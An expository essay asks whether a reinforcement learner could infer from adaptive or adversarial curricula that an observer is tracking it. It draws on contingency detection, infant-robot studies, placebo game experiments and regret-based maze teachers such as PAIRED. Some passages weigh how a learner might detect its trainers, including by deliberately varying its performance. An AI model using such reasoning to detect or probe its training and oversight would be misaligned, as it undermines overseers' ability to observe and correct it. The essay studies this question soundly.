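# Adaptive and adversarial curricula as evidence of an observer tracking the learner

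## How tasks can follow a learner, and what that could tell it

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error: it attempts a task, receives a score, and a training procedure adjusts it to make high scores more likely. Someone or something must also choose the tasks. Suppose one program learns to solve mazes by working on the same 1,000 mazes throughout training, while another starts in nearly empty rooms. Once the second program solves those reliably, its mazes gain walls and longer routes, and when it gets stuck they become easier again. Researchers often train systems on tasks that follow the learner in this way. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) shows mazes that grew from simple to intricate layouts as the learner's skill improved. A learner whose mazes change with its own success may have better evidence that something outside the maze is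 watching it than a learner whose mazes stay the same.

Some designers would like a capable system that knows nothing of people, or of itself as a thing in training. *Thoughts on Human Models* sets out the case for keeping knowledge of people out of such a system. A system with a good model of human judgement can produce work that looks good to its inspectors but isn't, and can manipulate people more easily. The essay suggests that a virtual world built by an algorithm is less likely to teach a system about people than human text and video are, but concedes that even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a predictor whose picture of the world contains no "me", which its author considers incompatible with reinforcement learning. One reader replied that removing every feedback loop that carries information about the agent should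 be enough, but doubted that anyone could do it. An adaptive curriculum is one such loop. More recently, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proposed a design that keeps the model's deployed outputs from feeding back into its training. Their predictor does model people, since the aim is for it to have no stake in outcomes rather than to be ignorant of them.

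### Episodes, policies and curricula

An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting position until the learner reaches an end state or runs out of time. Each step may bring a reward, which is a number. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. A policy is the learner's rule for acting, a function from its observations to probabilities over its next action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Training changes the weights to raise the expected return.

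The teacher is whatever chooses or builds the tasks, and it may be a few lines of code. A task set is fixed if neither the content of the tasks nor their order depends on how the learner performs. The 1,000 mazes are fixed in this sense, and so is domain randomisation, in which a generator draws each new maze from a distribution that never changes. Less obviously, a timetable is fixed too. Jiang describes rudimentary curricula that sort tasks by an outside measure of difficulty, such as the distance to the goal. If the learner moves through that order purely on a schedule, its mazes get harder while it improves, but its performance doesn't affect them.

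In an adaptive curriculum, the learner's past performance affects what comes next. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as two linked updates. The learner's weights change according to the latest batch of experience, and the distribution over tasks changes according to the learner's record of returns and successes. With a fixed task set, only the weights change. The rule for changing the tasks might favour high learnability, a score that peaks for mazes the learner solves half the time. A curriculum is adversarial if the teacher is rewarded for exposing the learner's weaknesses, often through regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the learner's return.

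A learner could find it harder than expected to notice that its tasks are following it. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that a learner's experience changes as it improves, even when the distribution of tasks doesn't, because a better policy leads it into different situations. For example, a maze-solver that has learned to avoid dead ends sees more of the far side of every maze, even if no teacher is adjusting the mazes. Adaptive curricula can also track the learner badly. On a set of simulated physics tasks, the same researchers studied a method that replays the tasks on which the learner's predictions of its own return are most in error. Among the most complex tasks, the method kept giving high priority to ones the learner seldom solved. A learner in that position might struggle to tell its tasks from a badly chosen fixed set.

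They also ran a nearly direct test of whether the curriculum depends on the learner. They kept the selection rule fixed and changed only the learner, capping the size of its weights and altering how it learned to predict returns. The same rule then produced a different curriculum, although the tasks contained about as many shapes as before. Experimenters can compare two learners under one rule, but a learner has only its own history, and the difference may not appear in any task feature it can readily see.

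### Dependence, measurement and an observer

"Something is watching me" combines three claims that need separate support. The first is dependence, meaning that the tasks depend on what the learner does. The second is measurement, meaning that some process registers how well the learner is doing and passes the result on. The third and strongest is that there is an observer, an agent outside the learner's world that measures the learner and acts on the result for a purpose.

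Tasks can depend on what a learner does without anything measuring the learner, just as a footpath wears deeper where people walk although nothing counts them. A learner can also be measured while its tasks stay the same. During training on the 1,000 fixed mazes, the procedure computes a return for every episode and uses it to adjust the weights, and the engineers probably look at the learning curve. People are measuring that learner for a purpose as much as they are the one whose mazes get harder, but its mazes show no sign of it. An unresponsive world is therefore poor evidence that nobody is watching, and a responsive one may only reveal a kind of measurement that both learners undergo.

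A thermostat shows why measurement doesn't imply an observer. The heating depends on the room's temperature and a sensor measures that temperature, so both of the weaker claims hold, but nothing in the device cares whether the room is warm. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass the test, and the purpose lies with the designers.

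Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning: a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent by their definition, but the process that trained it is. Their test also applies to teachers. A teacher that scores mazes with a fixed formula is like the thermostat, because it would keep selecting the same kind of maze even if those mazes began to ruin the learner. An adversarial teacher that itself learns from reward would change its choices if their effects changed, at least during its training, so it would seem to count as an agent. Even then, its goal may be only to raise its own score, while the goal of producing a maze-solver belongs to the people who set it up, as the thermostat's purpose belongs to its designers.

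Kenton and colleagues list several alternatives to their definition of an agent. The cybernetic tradition counts as an agent anything whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective, which on an ordinary reading includes a thermostat. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" asks whether it is useful to understand a thing's behaviour as an attempt to optimise something. Under definitions this broad, a teacher that measures and responds is an observer almost by stipulation, but so is a thermostat, so calling the teacher one establishes little. Kenton and colleagues' stricter definition is more relevant to whether a learner could discover its trainers.

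Someone who finds a thermostat in a cave can rightly infer that people have been there, because they already know that people make thermostats. They could not learn this just from watching it switch on and off. A learner that has encountered only mazes lacks that background knowledge, so it cannot infer a maker in the same way. It would also have to rule out processes that respond to it without any agent intending it, as a prey species becomes faster when its predators do.

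### How much an observation should count

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, states what to do with it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a learner starts with odds of 1 to 9 that its mazes depend on its performance rather than follow a fixed order. It fails several mazes in a row, and the next one is easier. Suppose an easier maze at that point has probability 0.8 if the mazes depend on performance and 0.2 if the order is fixed.

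likelihood ratio = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

new odds = (1/9) × 4 = 4/9, a probability of about 31%

If the mazes get easier again after another run of failures, and this is independent of the earlier easing under each hypothesis, the odds rise to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. Mazes that only get harder as the learner improves would be much weaker evidence, because that pattern is nearly as probable under a timetable that runs from easy to hard as under an adaptive teacher. Failures and setbacks are more informative because a timetable doesn't change in response to them.

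Suppose the rival hypothesis is instead a blind process that responds to the learner. If both it and an observer make the easing 80% probable, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand easings would leave the odds between them unchanged. An observation can therefore be strong evidence that the tasks depend on the learner without favouring an observer over a blind responsive process. To favour the observer, the learner would need some feature of the tasks that is more probable under a purposeful teacher than under a purposeless one. A full calculation also needs the starting odds that there is an observer, which the likelihood ratio doesn't provide.

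### Memory and weights

All of this assumes that the learner can combine the relevant observations, which it might do in its internal state or in its weights. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, built a learner that uses both. Its network is recurrent, meaning that it carries an internal state from each step to the next, and it receives its own past actions and rewards as input. Each trial consists of several episodes in a row on the same task. The internal state persists across the episodes of a trial and resets when a new trial begins. Training changes the weights slowly, over many trials.

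One of their tasks was a maze whose walls and target stayed in place for the length of a trial. Reaching the target earned a reward of 1, and each step carried a penalty of 0.04. The best strategy was to explore during the first episode and head straight for the target in later ones. To do this, the learner has to keep the target's location in its internal state between episodes, because its weights hold general skill at mazes but no map of this one.

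More recent work shows that learners can improve substantially through memory alone. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) froze their learners' weights and had the learners search a dark room repeatedly for a key and then a door. The success rate rose from about 0.15 on the first attempt to above 0.8 on the ninth, while a version without long-term memory stayed near its first-attempt rate. Memory also guided where the learner went. When the researchers replaced one task's memory with another's, the learner tended to go to the place where the other task's key had been.

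*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) reports an experiment that wiped a recurrent agent's state between episodes and instead told the agent which task it was facing. The resulting agent resembled one with its memory intact, which suggests that the memory had held a belief about which task was current. Such a belief does not include how the task compares with earlier ones or how well the learner was doing when the tasks changed.

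Adaptive curricula usually work across tasks, over thousands or millions of episodes. A policy that forgets each episode cannot compare its current tasks with earlier ones. A policy whose memory lasts for a single trial can do little more, because it sees only one maze. Longer memory makes the comparison possible, but the learner may not use it that way. Wang and colleagues also ran their learners for 4,000 steps without a reset while the room's layout changed about every 500 steps. Their main design completed a door in 34% of the later layouts, against 72% for the version without long-term memory, possibly because information about the old room misdirected the search in the new one. Reward alone had shaped what that memory kept, so a learner would presumably keep a record of how tasks respond to its performance only if doing so had increased its reward.

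The weights span the whole of training and can retain a trace of its order. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small language model in six stages on facts about people whose names they had replaced with random strings. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish first-stage names from last-stage names about 90% of the time, including names it had not seen before. After some further training, the model itself could output a name's stage with about 80% accuracy. Thirty more passes over all the material, shuffled together, reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

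This makes it plausible that a learner's weights could distinguish early mazes from late ones, but that is far less than registering that the choice of mazes depended on the learner. A fixed timetable and an adaptive teacher can both leave a trace of the order, so to tell them apart the weights would also have to hold how well the learner was doing when each change came. The trace is also an unreliable guide to when a stage first occurred, because when the researchers trained the model again on an earlier stage's material, that stage moved to the "most recent" end. And the model reported stages only after training on examples labeled with the correct answers, which a learner trained only on mazes would not have.

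Language-model agents differ because their memory can be a long text. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that use such a context to adapt to new tasks without changing their weights, and notes that the context may cover several episodes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports experiments on four benchmarks in which learning through context gave the largest gain of any single method, and adding weight updates raised the average further. Such an agent can have its earlier tasks and its own results on them together in its context and compare them, which the maze-solver's memory does not allow.

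## How people judge whether something is responding to them

A learner that can compare its earlier tasks and results still has to work out whether the tasks depended on the results. People face a version of this problem from birth, because some things around them respond to what they do and others don't. An event is contingent if it depends on what the subject just did, and psychologists call the ability to recognize this contingency detection. Infants in experiments have easier conditions than most machine learners, because any response comes within seconds and they can try again at once.

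### A robot that responded and a robot on replay

The developmental psychologist John Watson proposed that infants recognise people more by how people respond to them than by appearance. Butko and Movellan (2010), in *Detecting contingencies*, recount an experiment Watson published in 1972. Over four daily ten-minute sessions, two-month-olds learned that their own movements turned a mobile above the crib, and they began to smile and coo at it, while infants whose mobile moved independently of them did not.

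Watson and Javier Movellan tried something similar in 1986 with ten-month-olds and a robot, and described the experiment in full in *The Development of Gaze Following as a Bayesian Systems Identification Problem* (Movellan and Watson, 2002). They randomly assigned 28 infants to two groups of 14. The robot was a box-shaped head with an abstract pattern on each side and no eyes or mouth. It could turn left or right, flash lights and make sounds. Each infant sat on its mother's lap, and the mother wore dark glasses that kept her from seeing the robot, which made it hard for her to prompt the infant.

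For one group, the robot responded when the infant vocalised or suddenly moved an arm or leg. It also turned to face sounds in the room, including sounds from a small box to one side. Each infant in the other group was a yoked control, meaning that the robot replayed the lights, sounds and turns it had produced for one particular infant in the first group, with the same timing, regardless of what the control infant did.

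Over three and a half minutes, infants with the responsive robot vocalised or made sudden limb movements 10.33 times a minute, compared with 1.84 times a minute for infants with the replay. The researchers then tested whether the infants would follow the robot's "gaze". The robot turned to one side four times for each infant, for seven seconds each time. Infants who had met the responsive robot looked where it had turned on 32.29% of these trials, compared with 18.35% for the control group. Movellan and Watson recall that the control infants all seemed rather bored, while one infant in the responsive group laughed and "conversed" so loudly that a worried member of staff came in.

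The replay gives both infants in a pair the same number and kind of robot acts, with the same timing, so only the relation of those acts to the infant's behaviour differs. A comparison with a still robot would have established much less, because a still robot provides no lights or noise, and these may excite an infant even when they are unrelated to what the infant does. Experimenters can do the same with a machine by replaying one learner's curriculum to another.

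The control condition removed more than the robot's responsiveness to the infants, though. In the responsive condition, the robot turned towards a box that had just made a sound. In the control condition, the researchers randomised the boxes' lights and sounds, so the robot's turns predicted nothing about them. Infants in the responsive group could therefore have learned that interesting things lie where the robot turns, which would increase their gaze-following even if they had no sense that the robot was responding to them. This explanation fits less well with another result, which is that they also looked more often than the control infants (1.8 against 0.6 times a minute) towards the box on the other side, which the researchers describe as inactive during training. The vocalisations can also be explained without such a sense, because a response that follows a sound may simply reward the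 infant for making sounds. The robot's responsiveness clearly affected what the infants did, but the counts don't show whether they had anything like a belief about it.

The responsive robot relied on a human observer. Its computer could not detect the infants' movements or sounds, so Movellan watched them and signalled with a joystick whenever one did something of interest. A microphone and a motion sensor set to the same thresholds would have made the robot behave the same way, and the infants could not have told the difference. The researchers also recorded the control infants' behaviour, but nothing in the replay showed that they were being observed, just as a fixed set of mazes would not show this to a learner.

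### A detector with two hypotheses

The infants had no second group to compare themselves with, so each had to find the dependence in a few minutes of its own history. In *An Infomax Controller for Real Time Detection of Social Contingency*, Movellan works out how an ideal reasoner would do this.

Movellan models the infant as a device with one sensor, which registers sound or silence, and one action, making a sound. The model divides time into short steps. The calculation excludes the moment just after the device makes a sound, because the device is hearing itself. Next comes the agent period, when a person's reply would arrive if anyone were responding. The time after that, until the device makes another sound, is background.

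One hypothesis is that a responsive agent is present, and the sensor's rate of activity in agent periods is unrelated to its rate in background periods. The other is that no responsive agent is present, and the rate is the same in both. The rates aren't known beforehand, because rooms differ in how noisy they are and people differ in how often they reply, so the model starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. People who are not responding count as background. For example, two adults chatting beside the crib make noise, but they are no more likely to do so just after the infant has made a sound.

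Let a be the number of agent-period steps with sound and b the number with silence, and let c and d be the same counts for background steps. When the rate is unknown in this way, the probability of a particular sequence with a sounds and b silences is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, where a! means a × (a − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1. The log-likelihood ratio, which Butko and Movellan derive step by step, is then:

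log LR = log [a! b! / (a + b + 1)!] + log [c! d! / (c + d + 1)!] − log [(a + c)! (b + d)! / (a + b + c + d + 1)!]

The two added terms measure how well separate rates account for the counts, and the subtracted term measures how well a single rate does.

If the device has heard sound in all four of its agent-period steps and silence in all four of its background steps, the likelihood ratio is 25.2. This raises an initial 1% probability that something is responding to about 20%. If the device then does nothing for four more background steps and hears only silence, the ratio rises to 143 and the probability to about 59%. In a noisier room, with sound in half of the eight background steps, the same four replies give a ratio of only about 2.

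Doing nothing helps because a reply is only informative in comparison with what happens unprompted. The device needs to observe both what follows its sounds and what happens without them. If it never makes a sound, it has no agent periods, so a and b are zero, the remaining terms cancel and the log ratio is 0, however busy the room is. If it always makes a new sound before the previous agent period has ended, it never collects any background observations, and the log ratio is again 0. Movellan concludes that the subject must act at least once and refrain at least once to learn anything, which raises the question of whether an AI learner would have to vary its performance deliberately.

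A high ratio is evidence only of dependence. Butko and Movellan point out that "responsive agent present" is just a convenient label for a pattern of contingencies, and that Watson's two-month-olds seem to have grouped responsive mobiles with responsive people. The formula also registers a difference between the two rates in either direction, so something that fell silent whenever the infant spoke would pass the test as easily as something that answered.

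### Forty-three seconds with Baby-9

One infant in the responsive group, known as Baby-9, appeared to be testing the robot. In the first 43 seconds he vocalised seven times, at 5.6, 9.4, 20.1, 25.6, 32.1, 37.9 and 41.7 seconds, and the robot followed each vocalisation with sounds and lights. Between vocalisations he fell silent, as if waiting for an answer. Movellan reports that most people who watch the video agree that Baby-9 had detected by the third or fourth vocalisation that the robot was responding to him.

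To find out whether this pace made sense, Movellan gave the simulated device the goal of timing its sounds to reduce its uncertainty about the two hypotheses as much as possible over the steps ahead. Under the best policy, the device always waits until the agent period is over. It then makes a new sound only if its uncertainty about the agent-period rate is at least about nine times its uncertainty about the background rate, after adjusting for the number of observations it has of each. A device that planned only one step ahead would never make a sound, because it would first hear its own noise, which carries no information.

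Movellan set the agent period at 0.8 to 2.4 seconds after each sound, based on how quickly four people, aged 4 to 35, replied to an artificial character over 150 trials. Movellan also set the starting probability of a responsive agent low, at 0.01, so that the device would need a good deal of evidence. With a partner that replied every time in an otherwise silent room, the device made six sounds in 43 seconds, on average 5.92 seconds apart, compared with a reported 5.83 seconds for Baby-9. Its estimate of the probability that something was responding passed one half by the fourth reply, about 30 seconds in, and was close to 1 by the end.

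This account of what Baby-9 was doing is suggestive but thin, because it rests on a handful of intervals from one infant, whom the researchers singled out because his recording was so telling. With so few intervals, the lack of a significant difference between the infant and the simulation is weak evidence that the two are alike. An infant might also leave five or six seconds between sounds out of habit, after months of taking turns with adults. The simulation is more convincing as evidence that three or four replies can justify confidence, even for a subject who starts out sceptical, if the room is quiet, the partner always replies and the subject already knows the delay. A small humanoid robot running the same policy could reliably tell within three or four sounds whether somebody in an ordinary office was replying to it, and needed a few more in a crowded poster session.

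Butko and Movellan also asked whether a system could learn such a policy from experience. They rewarded a reinforcement learner for reducing its own uncertainty about whether something was responding. After about 60,000 simulated vocalisations, their rough estimate of how many an infant makes in its first ten months, it gathered information at least 99.5% as well as an ideal policy that required far more computation. But they had built both hypotheses and the length of the delay into the learner, and they rewarded it for settling this question. A maze-solver rewarded for reaching a target has none of these advantages. Movellan notes that choosing between given hypotheses may take seconds, but discovering the causal structure behind them may take months or years of data. For a learner in an adaptive curriculum, that structure would include how long after a success or failure the tasks change.

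### Finding a partner without recognising one

A person can repeatedly find a responsive partner without being able to tell that the partner is responsive. The evidence comes from an experiment on adults reported in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, 2009). *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) gives detailed figures for it. Ten pairs of people took part, blindfolded and in separate rooms. Each person used a computer mouse to slide a small sensor along a 600-pixel line whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever the sensor passed over something, the person felt the same touch on one finger, whatever the thing was.

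Each player could come across a static object, the partner's sensor, or a moving lure. The lure stayed 50 pixels from the partner's sensor and copied its every movement but didn't respond to the player, which makes it a sort of live yoked control. When the two sensors met, both players felt a touch and could react, but when a player touched the lure, the partner felt nothing. The players' task was to click whenever they judged that they had met their partner.

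| What the player had touched | Share of clicks | Share of contacts | Clicks relative to contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 66% | 52% | 1.26 |
| Moving lure | 23% | 15% | 1.51 |
| Static object | 11% | 33% | 0.33 |

Two thirds of the clicks followed contact with the partner because players met the partner so often. The last column adjusts for this by dividing the share of clicks by the share of contacts. Players clicked about four times as readily after touching something that moved as after touching the static object, but no more readily for the partner than for the lure, which is evidence against their having recognized the partner.

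Lenay and Stewart explain this by nearly all players' habit of reversing direction when they feel a touch, to find the thing again. When two sensors meet, both players reverse, and they keep crossing back and forth over each other. When a player touches the lure, the partner feels nothing and moves on, so the lure doesn't stay nearby. Players seem to have clicked after many touches from something they could not pin to one place. This rule usually picks out the partner, but it fails when the partner is hovering around some other object 50 pixels away, because the lure then hovers around the player.

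Responsiveness thus led the players to click correctly by changing what they ran into, so they did not have to detect it. Anyone who looked only at the click totals would credit them with an ability they did not show. Someone could make the same mistake about a machine that does well in a world that adapts to it.

People can tell the partner from the lure when they have a better way to keep track of each object. In another experiment, with 20 participants, Lenay and Stewart gave each kind of object its own sound (a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell), shuffled the sounds between sessions and asked afterwards which sound had belonged to which object. In half the sessions, the lure replayed movements the partner had made in an earlier session. Participants matched all three sounds correctly in 60 of 80 cases, and in 85% of cases by the last session. Almost everyone identified the static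 object, so a guess between the other two would have been right half the time. Distinct sounds let a player build a separate record for each object, much as Movellan's detector keeps separate counts.

*Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues, 2016) describes another variant, in which the players cooperated and had only one click per trial. These players did distinguish the partner from the lure, although every touch felt the same. When both clicked correctly, they tended to do so within a short time of each other and after much turn-taking. Turn-taking may have helped them directly by letting each player compare stretches of acting with stretches of holding still.

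### When a response is not enough to suggest an agent

Concluding that a thing is an agent is a further step beyond establishing that it responds. Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, studied that step in infants of 12 and 13 months, with 25 infants in each condition. The infants watched a faceless, furry object that could beep and flash a light. For one minute an experimenter talked to it and smiled at it, and it beeped back in turn. The object then turned to one side, and the researchers measured how long the infants looked in that direction and in the opposite one.

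After the conversation, infants looked more in the direction the object had turned. They also did this when the experimenter playfully clapped hands at the object instead of talking, though the effect appeared only in looking time and not in two other common measures. They did not do this when the experimenter clapped two sticks together with a neutral expression, even though the object beeped back in the same pattern. It made no difference if the experimenter gazed intently at the object throughout. Adults gave similar results when Beier and Carey asked them to describe what the object had done. After the conversation, 11 of 19 used mental terms such as "looking" or "wanting", compared with 2 of 17 after the stick-clapping.

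The subject was a bystander in all of these conditions, and Beier and Carey limit their conclusion to such cases. When an object responds to the infant's own behaviour, the kind of behaviour seems to matter much less. They cite experiments in which infants followed the attention of an object or animated figure that had responded to their vocalisations, leg kicks or gaze direction. A learner whose tasks depend on its performance is closer to those infants than to the bystanders. But a response to one's own acts need not come from someone else, since pianos and mirrors also respond very reliably. Watson suggested that infants from about four months prefer things whose responses are frequent but imperfect, and that this preference steers them towards people.

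Researchers also disagree about what gaze-following shows. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey, inspired by the robot experiment, studied 83 twelve-month-olds and concluded that infants follow a responsive object's turns because they attribute intentions to it. Movellan and Watson suggest instead that infants group things by how they respond and treat a new thing like the rest of its group. A group might contain some people, some animals and some toys, so an infant could interact with a robot without concluding that anyone is there. Beier and Carey's stick-clapping result is hard to reconcile with the idea that turn-taking alone is enough. They suggest that observers match what they see to social behaviour they already know.

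### Games that seemed to adapt

Adults can also find responsiveness where there is none. Some computer games adjust their difficulty to the player, as an adaptive curriculum does. In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) tested the effect of falsely telling players that a game was adaptive. Twenty-one people played two 20-minute sessions of *Don't Starve*, in which the player gathers materials and avoids monsters in a randomly generated wilderness. Before one session, the researchers told them that the game would adapt its world to their performance. It did not, and the worlds differed between sessions only by chance. On a questionnaire about immersion, or how absorbed a player feels, the supposedly adaptive session averaged 119.86 and the other 111.90. The order of the sessions made no significant difference.

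The players also described what they thought the adaptation had done. One noticed that "when low on health there were more flowers around". Another chose not to chase a spider on the first night, was charged by three on the second, and saw this as a change of tactics. Eleven players found the supposedly adaptive session harder than the other and ten found it easier, and players attributed both differences to the game adapting to them.

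Denisova and Cairns deliberately kept their explanation vague, so "adaptive" could mean helpful or demanding, and a random world supplied plenty of examples of both. Neither abundance nor scarcity supports a hypothesis that predicts both equally. Movellan's detector avoids this error because it fixes in advance when a reply is due and counts silences as well as sounds. The players remembered the flowers that appeared when they needed them but did not count the times when none did.

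When asked directly, ten of the 21 players said the game had learned from their behaviour and five said it hadn't really adapted, although the researchers report that all 21 believed an adaptive system was present until the debriefing. The effect on immersion was larger among players who had never heard of adaptive AI.

People who compare two sessions may look for differences, so Denisova and Cairns repeated the experiment with 40 new players who had one session each. They told half that the game adapted. Immersion averaged 124.15 in that group and 116.00 in the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, the informed players rated the statement that the game changed when they were doing too well or too badly at 3.20, against 1.90 for the rest. The uninformed players still gave an average of 3.05 to the statement that the game generated things according to their character's needs, so the random world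 may have seemed somewhat responsive even without the suggestion. One informed player commented that "it's a random environment so difficult to tell if it's changed".

Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, separately tested the effects of adaptive difficulty and of being told about it. In a 90-second shooting game with 120 players, half had an ordinary timer and half had one that sped up or slowed down according to their score. Within each half, a third of the players were told nothing about adaptation, a third were told that the timer adapted, and a third were also told how. Both the adaptation and the information raised immersion. The two had no significant interaction, so the information raised immersion about as much for players whose timer didn't adapt as for those whose timer did. In pairwise comparisons,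 only being told how the timer adapted differed significantly from being told nothing.

A second game, which 60 people played for two ten-minute sessions, used a more conventional method. It adjusted the player's health and strength, and the distance at which monsters noticed the player, according to how the previous level had gone. Again both the adaptation and the information raised immersion, with no significant interaction between them on the overall score. The effect of a false description had not worn off after 20 minutes.

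These later experiments measured immersion, which doesn't show whether players detected the adaptation, so they provide little evidence of how many could have told a real adaptation from a sham one. The limited evidence suggests that many could not. The changes in the timer's speed were not perceptible. In the longer game, the researchers asked only the players they had told to expect adaptation to comment on it, and those comments suggest that players often failed to notice it even when it was there.

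## Teachers rewarded for the learner's regret

The adaptive games in the placebo experiments followed human-written rules, such as making a timer's speed depend on the player's score. In reinforcement learning, developers often specify only what can vary, such as where a maze's walls, start and goal go, and leave a teacher to choose the settings. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) calls this unsupervised environment design. In the paper's method, PAIRED, the teacher is a neural network that learns from reward.

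### A maze-builder and two maze-solvers

PAIRED trains three networks together. The protagonist is the learner that the researchers want to end up with, and the adversary builds its mazes. The antagonist is a second maze-solver, whose successes count in the adversary's favour. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. It places the start, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time. Its only inputs are the half-built maze, a count of its steps and some random numbers, which let it vary its mazes.
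2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times, separately. Each sees only a patch of 5 by 5 squares and the direction it is facing.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return, which gives an estimate of the protagonist's regret.
4. Training adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

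The best achievable return on a newly generated maze is unknown, so the return from the antagonist's best attempt serves as an estimate of it.

In the maze task, reaching the goal after M steps out of T allowed earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and failing earns 0. Suppose T is 250 and the antagonist's best attempt takes 50 steps, for a return of 0.82 (leaving out discounting). The protagonist fails three times and succeeds once, in 150 steps, which earns 0.46, so its average return is 0.115. The estimated regret is 0.82 − 0.115, or about 0.71.

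Earlier researchers used minimax training, which rewards an adversary just for making the learner fail. The adversary can always win by walling off the goal, so the learner fails every time, however skilled it is, and has nothing to learn from. Under PAIRED, an impossible maze gives both solvers a return of 0, so the regret is 0 and the adversary gains nothing. Among mazes that only the antagonist solves, the adversary gains more from easier ones. The regret is 0.93 if the antagonist needs 20 steps, but only 0.28 if it needs 200. The adversary's best choice is therefore the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to find a harder one.

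Dennis and colleagues saw the same contrast outside mazes, with a simulated hopping robot and an adversary that pushed on its joints. They capped the strength of the pushes and raised the cap over 300 rounds of training. Once the cap reached its maximum, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary also lowered the reward but kept the task feasible.

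### What the equilibrium result requires

A minimax regret policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret across all mazes. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has such a policy if training ends with the three networks in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could do better by changing alone, and if the adversary and the antagonist also couldn't do better by changing together. The proof treats those two as a single player against the protagonist in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, then applies the standard minimax theorem.

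The second condition matters because some equilibria are useless. Suppose neither solver ever moves and the adversary builds only impossible mazes. The solvers can't gain by moving, since the goal is out of reach, and the adversary can't gain by building a solvable maze, since both solvers would fail on that too. But the adversary and antagonist would both gain if the adversary built a solvable maze and the antagonist solved it. Without the second condition, the proof guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every maze, which means little if the antagonist performs badly.

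Dennis and colleagues ran into something close to this trap when they tried an adversary that went through the grid square by square and could fill any number of squares. The longest paths its protagonists learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version limited to 50 blocks. The researchers suspect that the untrained adversary built too many impossible mazes, which gave it no regret to learn from.

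If success and failure earn clearly different returns, and some policy solves every solvable maze, then a minimax regret policy also solves them all. But the paper acknowledges that several networks learning together may never reach an equilibrium. If the protagonist reached zero regret on every maze, it would also lose its evidence of a teacher, because every maze would earn the adversary the same reward and the adversary's choices would no longer depend on the learner.

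### The maze results of 2020

The researchers tested trained protagonists on human-designed mazes that the protagonists had never seen. They ran each method five times and gave each resulting learner ten attempts at each maze.

| Training mazes | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's training mazes began with few blocks and short paths and became more complex, while the random ones stayed much the same throughout.

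In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that learners trained on random mazes succeeded in 76% of attempts across eight hand-designed mazes. Learners trained by a teacher that learned to build whole mazes in advance, as PAIRED's does, succeeded in only 34%, apparently because the teacher's mazes were too alike. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) had reported that PAIRED could match the best rival methods if the networks received a bonus for varied choices and one solver also learned to imitate the other. Mead and colleagues nevertheless judge that learned maze-builders tend to do worse than methods that pick from random mazes.

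A PAIRED protagonist has little direct evidence of the antagonist and the adversary, the two networks working against it. It never encounters the antagonist. The adversary receives no information about the protagonist while it builds a maze, so its mazes follow the protagonist only because training on past regret has changed the adversary's weights. The mazes also follow the gap between the protagonist's and antagonist's performance rather than the protagonist's own ability. If the antagonist stopped improving, the mazes could stop getting harder even though the protagonist could handle harder ones.

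In the runs behind the test results above, the protagonist's reward did depend on the performance of the antagonist, a network it could not observe. After each episode ended, the program spread the antagonist's best return over the steps of the episode and subtracted it from the protagonist's reward. Dennis and colleagues point out that the solvers could not tell why their reward varied, and that training on the plain maze reward led to more complex behaviour.

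### Teachers that keep, edit and select

Most of the rival methods don't use a learned adversary. In prioritized level replay, a generator produces random mazes and the learner attempts them. A formula scores each attempt, and the program stores the mazes with the highest scores. It then picks training mazes from this store, favouring those with high scores and those it hasn't used recently. In the stricter version, the learner's weights change only when it trains on stored mazes, not when it attempts new ones for scoring.

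The usual score, positive value loss, relies on the learner's own predictions. Alongside its policy, the learner trains a network that predicts the return it will get from its current position. At each step, the program works out how much better things went than this network predicted, counts any disappointment as zero, and averages the results over the episode:

score = (1/T) × the sum over steps of max(Aₜ, 0)

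Here Aₜ is the amount by which the outcome exceeded the prediction at step t. The score is supposed to approximate regret without using an antagonist.

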